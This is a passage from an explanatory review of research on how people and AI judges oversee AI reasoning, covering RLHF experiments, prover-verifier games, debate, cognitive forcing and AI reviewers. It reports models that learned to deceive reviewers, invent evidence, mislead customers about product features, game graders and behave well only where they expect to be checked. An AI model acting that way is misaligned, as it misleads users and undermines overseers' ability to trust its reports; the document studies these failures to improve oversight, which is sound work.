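Before training, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as made-up economic statistics, was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests.

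However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could identify a correct answer only by how the argument sounded.

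When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human reviewers. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training has this effect.

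The reviewers accepted more wrong answers, so Wen and colleagues still provide evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. But in the reading task, the model was much like one facing questions too hard for it, which can get more approval only by arguing well. The results are much weaker evidence about models that could learn the right answers.

### When the model could have been right

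In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that had the information they needed. In one setting, a shopping assistant could see a full table of product features, while the customer had to rely on its advice. Another language model played the customer and rated the assistant. When the ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but purchases got worse, until customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

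The researchers then simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the customer before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose together. In a follow-up study, human users also made better choices with an assistant trained on these later ratings, and were more satisfied with it. But the customers whose ratings were used for training were simulated, so the study doesn't show that human ratings would have corrupted the assistant in the same way.

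Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They rewarded a Google Gemini model when a weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, approved its solutions. The stronger model's accuracy rose to about 73%, then fell while approval kept rising, and the judge got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This fits the idea that a model first gains approval by being right and later by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

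When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at about 75% and held up for much longer than without one. Rewarding correct answers directly produced a peak of 77%. The critic needed a word limit, because otherwise it learned to win by writing at length.

Rewarding persuasion alone can have a more drastic effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained AI prosecutors to argue cases from the historical records of London's Old Bailey. They rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for moving an AI juror toward conviction. Against a skeptical juror, the prosecutors went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. Logical arguments also tended to move the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented claims.

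The judges in these experiments were AIs, which may be easier to exploit than people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the United States read texts about ten political issues to test the effects of training a model to persuade. After a small model learned to imitate persuasive arguments, its texts changed opinions somewhat more than before (by 0.30 standard deviations). Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had persuaded people more than the other, added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations).

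That last step is the closest to approval training, so the result is mildly reassuring. But the model learned from a fixed set of arguments and never received scores for its own, so it had less chance to learn readers' weaknesses. Political opinions also can't be checked against a correct answer, so the study can't show whether readers became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A better replication would train a capable model on human approval of checkable answers, give it all the information it needs, and measure how often new reviewers accept its mistakes.

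### Models that consider what the grader wants

A model can also learn to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model then behaves just like one that does what the developer intends.

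To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

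| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions also tended to side with the grader more on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

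The grader in the documents was an automated program, and the experiment didn't test whether o3's reasoning became more persuasive to people. But if a developer uses reviewers' approvals as a training signal, the reviewers become graders too. A reward-seeking model might then behave well where it predicts they will look and cut corners elsewhere.

Reading the trace would expose only some of this. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one.

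### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can instead reward legibility, meaning reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A much larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. Both roles earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as likely correct, but the "helpful" role had to produce correct solutions and the "sneaky" role incorrect ones. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones it had rated as likely correct, before the next round.

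The reviewer in the example at the start of this section accepted 80% of well-argued wrong answers and never improved. Here, each round trains the verifier to reject such answers, so persuasive mistakes become harder to produce.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. Rewarding the prover only for correct answers had made it very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. After training with the verifier, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before any of this training. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with the reward for correct answers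 alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

People therefore benefited from training in which no human had judged the reasoning. But the method requires known answers, and the main human test covered only solutions from the helpful role. In a smaller pilot study, people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, though the researchers warn that the study's design was flawed. One of those solutions calculates how much paint will cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calls for four gallons instead of three. Everything after that follows correctly, so a reader with 45 seconds could easily miss the error.

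When the verifier was far too small, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, while keeping the answer. In their tests, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original method. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. The rewriting also happens after the fact, so it isn't evidence of how the solver found the answer.

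### Why it matters whether a trace was written to please

A trace can warn a reviewer of a mistake only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose the forensic software is right about 80% of its matches, and its traces contain a serious doubt for 60% of wrong matches and 20% of right ones. Seeing a doubt lowers the probability that a match is right to 57%, and seeing none raises it to 89%. If the software firm then retrains the model on analysts' approval of its traces, and analysts reject more matches when they see doubts, the model learns to leave doubts out. Once no trace contains a doubt, reading the trace no longer moves the analyst's estimate from 80% for any match.

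If a developer has never rewarded a trace for how it looks to readers, hesitations and abandoned attempts are more likely to remain in the text, and a reviewer has more reason to treat them as evidence. The trace may still be unfaithful, since a model can omit what influenced it. Training the final answers for approval might also affect the trace, because the same model writes both.

Reasoning traces can become hard to use when training doesn't target them, as happened when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 84,000 traces from 12 models by measuring how well weaker models could finish the tasks when given incomplete traces. Traces from the most accurate models were among the least useful. People may have similar trouble, since participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM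 Performance?* found DeepSeek R1's raw traces harder to interpret than summaries.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning trace separate from the text it presents to readers. They warn that training the trace to be legible could limit the model's accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. Under their proposal, the analyst would get a clear argument with citations she could check, and the firm would keep the unaltered trace for investigating how the model reached its answer. She would still need to know which of the two she was reading. If the firm had used analysts' approvals to train the model to write the argument she reads, earlier records of how often its arguments were sound would no longer be a reliable guide, and the firm would have to test it again on cases with known answers.

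## What helps reviewers weigh AI reasoning better?

An organization that can't retrain an AI can still change what its reviewers see and when they see it. Most remedies researchers have tested lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but few clearly do so without making them equally suspicious of right answers. The better results have come mostly from giving reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack.

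### People with AI, compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and people with AI help. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone. They did 0.46 better than people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better. Showing people the AI's explanations or stated confidence made no significant difference.

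One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns. Its AI was right 73% of the time, both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds, and 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

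The bird result supports this, but people could score below the AI on the reviews without being any worse at choosing when to trust it. Suppose that on both tasks they switched to the AI's answer at the average rates Berger and colleagues found, which were 34% of disagreements when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would score 81% on the birds, the same as people alone, and 63% on the reviews, ten points below the AI.

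The same team has since automated its meta-analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but the pattern matches that of the earlier meta-analysis.

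In the update, unlike in the 2024 analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But people can gain just by accepting more of an accurate AI's answers, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, so this isn't good evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the 2024 data and found that explanations were associated with a clear shortfall only when people got no feedback, though none of the studies had randomly assigned feedback.

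### Making people think before they see advice

People may gain little from explanations because they don't study them. Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgments by adding a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, its list of ingredients left out the one highest in carbohydrates, so a careful reader could notice the mistake.

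Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice. These three forcing steps had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
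| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people when the AI was wrong but didn't make them more accurate overall. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. On these figures, forcing made people more suspicious of the AI's suggestions (acceptance bias moved from −0.47 to −0.19), but it also seems to have made them somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.22 to 0.49).

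If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. An overseer who must catch rare and serious mistakes might accept this loss of accuracy. But even with forcing, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing makes a system less acceptable to users, although the evidence is mixed. People rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs are unpopular, or that people who trust an AI check it less.

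In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate systems that demand effort. He says people usually abandon such systems when making routine decisions.

Forcing may also help some reviewers more than others. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. They and the people who enjoy it less improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone. Making their own choice first doesn't fully protect reviewers either, since participants in the hiring experiment did so and the AI's reasoning still swayed them.

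### Warnings, highlights and second opinions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of altering a language model's advice. One added a fixed disclaimer telling readers to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out. The 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and its figures for discrimination and acceptance bias are calculated from the published rates.

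| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting and leaving answers unstated both reduced over-reliance significantly, but people also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. To judge whether reliance had become more appropriate, Bo and colleagues divided the first column by the second, the same kind of ratio that Bayes' rule uses. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly.

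The disclaimer's success is surprising because it was identical for right and wrong advice, so it couldn't help readers distinguish them. It could have worked only by making them read more carefully, yet it added less reading time than the other two changes. The evidence is also weak (p = 0.04, among many comparisons), and people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

Participants also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and nothing improved appropriate reliance in this task. When the advice left out the final figure, the share of people who moved toward it fell from 91% to 67% for helpful advice and from 85% to 57% for unhelpful advice. Their ability to discriminate between the two hardly changed (0.30 with the figure, 0.26 without), so omitting the figure only made people less willing to use the advice.

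Always showing people a second opinion may not make their judgments more accurate, though it seems more useful than a warning because it can contain new information about the case. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people use an AI's help to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's, people relied less on wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. It made little difference whether they were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

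In a third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who did became less likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations and no more likely to reject correct ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker because people chose whether to ask.

### Arguments for both answers

A reviewer who reads only the case for an answer may not think of the case against it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether showing both would help. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims were based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to judge. Depending on their group, people saw the claim alone or with one of four aids: ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, ten Wikipedia passages, or those passages plus ChatGPT's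 verdict and explanation.

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, whether or not they had seen it.

| | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
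| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Showing people explanations for both sides greatly reduced over-reliance, but they distinguished ChatGPT's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones about as well as people who saw one explanation. They mainly stopped favoring ChatGPT's verdict. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, two-sided explanations also differed from one-sided ones mostly in how inclined people were to accept the AI's answer.

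One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third, citing Wikipedia, when arguing for it. Readers who saw only the two arguments had no way to tell which ranking was right.

In about a quarter of the judgments that Si and colleagues analyzed, both explanations supported the same verdict, sometimes because ChatGPT had failed to argue for its assigned side. This agreement gave readers a useful clue, but a more capable model might remove it by producing good arguments for both sides.

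The Wikipedia passages may have improved discrimination a little more, though with 16 people per group the difference could be due to chance. Reading them took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation, which would add hours of work for a reviewer with hundreds of cases.

### Debate in front of a human judge

In a debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers and can attack each other's claims before a judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for AI oversight in 2018, hoping it would be easier to refute a lie than to defend one.

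Early tests of debate with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't read the whole passage answered no more accurately with these arguments, although well-chosen excerpts did help them. Adding counterarguments didn't help either in a follow-up study the same year.

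Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges had not read the story being debated and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single advisor, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

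In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. Rewarding a single advisor for persuasion can make its wrong answers more convincing, but in a debate the opponent can use the same skill to expose the errors.

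More recently, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change instead of stories. People judged the claims 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from a single AI. The critic in the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues also helped, but the judge there was an AI.

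Who had access to the evidence probably explains much of the difference between the early failures and later successes. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, only the debaters could read the story, so each genuine quotation gave the judge information she couldn't otherwise get. If one debater left out an inconvenient sentence, the other had a reason to quote it. Parrish and colleagues found that excerpts helped readers but arguments didn't, which suggests that evidence matters more than the rhetoric around it.

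*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation, though its judges were AIs. Debate led to more accurate answers than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

The comparison also favors debate, because an advisor who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than most AI systems in use. In the debates over stories, someone always argued for the right answer. If two AIs argue over which of two suspects wrote a message, but a third person wrote it, neither AI has a reason to say so.

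The forensic analyst is between these situations. She can open any of the files, but she can't read thousands of them, so a debate could help by directing her to the ones that one side would prefer to ignore. The software would need to confirm that quotations were real, because otherwise a debater could invent them. Neither debater could mention the custody record, because only she has it.

### Judging separately

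Another option is not to show reviewers the AI's advice at all. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Suppose people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, their mistakes are unrelated, and there are only two possible answers. The accuracy of judging separately is

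pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her. In the third, only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. The accuracy of one person who receives the AI's advice is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

Here *H* and *F* are the shares of right and wrong advice that she adopts when it contradicts her own answer.

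If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, judging separately gives the right answer 74.4% of the time (48% + 7.2% + 19.2%). With the average habits from the ten datasets (*H* = 34% and *F* = 20%), one person with advice would be right 68.5% of the time. Following the AI every time would be more accurate than either, at 80%.

The method is less accurate than the AI alone because two people can overrule it. In 7.2% of cases both people are right and the AI is wrong, but in 12.8% both are wrong and the AI is right. That 5.6-point difference is the gap between the AI's 80% accuracy and the method's 74.4%. To match the AI, each person would need to be right two-thirds of the time. When both disagreed with the AI, they would then be as likely to be right as it was.

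Judging separately did better than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI also explained its advice, it was still clearly better to judge separately in 11 of 16 comparisons, but worse in three. Those three involved fake hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance and made poor tiebreakers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar benefit in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, where groups of people and AIs did best because they made different kinds of mistakes.

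But when the AI was wrong, judging separately was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. When the first person and the AI disagreed, tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. For people receiving advice, the figures were 34% and 20%. Based on these averages, tiebreakers were only slightly better at telling when the AI was right (d′ of 0.48, versus 0.43 for people with advice), so most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often. That was a good policy because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

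The method also requires people who can do the task without help, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital might reserve its senior doctors for breaking ties. But an overseer can't easily repeat several hours of an AI agent's work to see whether she reaches the same result.

### AI models as readers

If people have too little time to check an argument, an organization could have another AI read it first. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Three models, including one of the eight (Gemini 3.1 Pro), had written the solutions, and no errors were planted. The researchers identified the first false step in each flawed solution using physicists' annotations, a debate between two AIs and a final decision by the lead author. The table shows how often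 four of the eight models reported an error when they weren't given the correct answer.

| | Flagged flawed solutions | Flagged sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught more of the flawed solutions than any other model, but only because it objected to almost everything. If one solution in five were flawed, a warning from Fable 5 would raise the probability of a flaw from 20% to 82%, while a warning from DeepSeek V4 Flash would raise it only to 21%. On average, the eight models did modestly better than chance, catching 62% of the flawed solutions and passing 66% of the sound ones.

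Giving the models the correct answer improved these averages to 84% and 76%, but mostly by letting them compare answers instead of checking the argument. They flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but no more of the 24 that reached the right answer with a mistake along the way. Only two of those 24 mistakes undermined the main argument, so missing them would seldom mislead someone who cares only about the answer. Missing such mistakes would matter more to an overseer trying to detect an AI that gets acceptable results by unacceptable means.

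A false answer key did much more damage. When Yeadon and colleagues told the models that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct, Fable 5 flagged 19% of such solutions, down from 83% with no answer key. When a model had previously located the exact mistake, it now passed the solution more than half the time. When the false key contradicted sound solutions, the models flagged many more of them, and in most of these new warnings they blamed a specific step in the reasoning. False keys also occur outside experiments. Of the 99 exam questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a wrong or physically defective official answer.

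AI readers can also react to an account of how another AI did its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models evaluate restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The models always had the customer reviews needed to find any mistake. The study varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps that the recommending AI had supposedly taken. Some recommendations came with no trace, while others came with traces as detailed as a list of steps that included a supposed verification of the requirement the restaurant failed.

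The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace detail, so the traces didn't hide mistakes. But they also rejected 39% of the right recommendations when there was no trace and 60% when there was a detailed one. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones barely changed, so the traces mainly made them more suspicious, whereas people have usually become more accepting when they see an AI's reasoning. The results for models and people aren't directly comparable, because nobody gave these restaurant tasks to people.

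Nearly all of the effect came from three open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while two Claude models changed much less. When the models wrongly rejected a recommendation, their output often said it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced false rejections considerably, but the three open-weight models still rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew longer.

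Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the trace before an AI reader sees it, and labeling each piece of evidence with what it describes. They calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed trace would be worth including only if missing a mistake were about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. When an AI reader rejects 60% of correct work, the people whose time it was supposed to save have to deal with those rejections.
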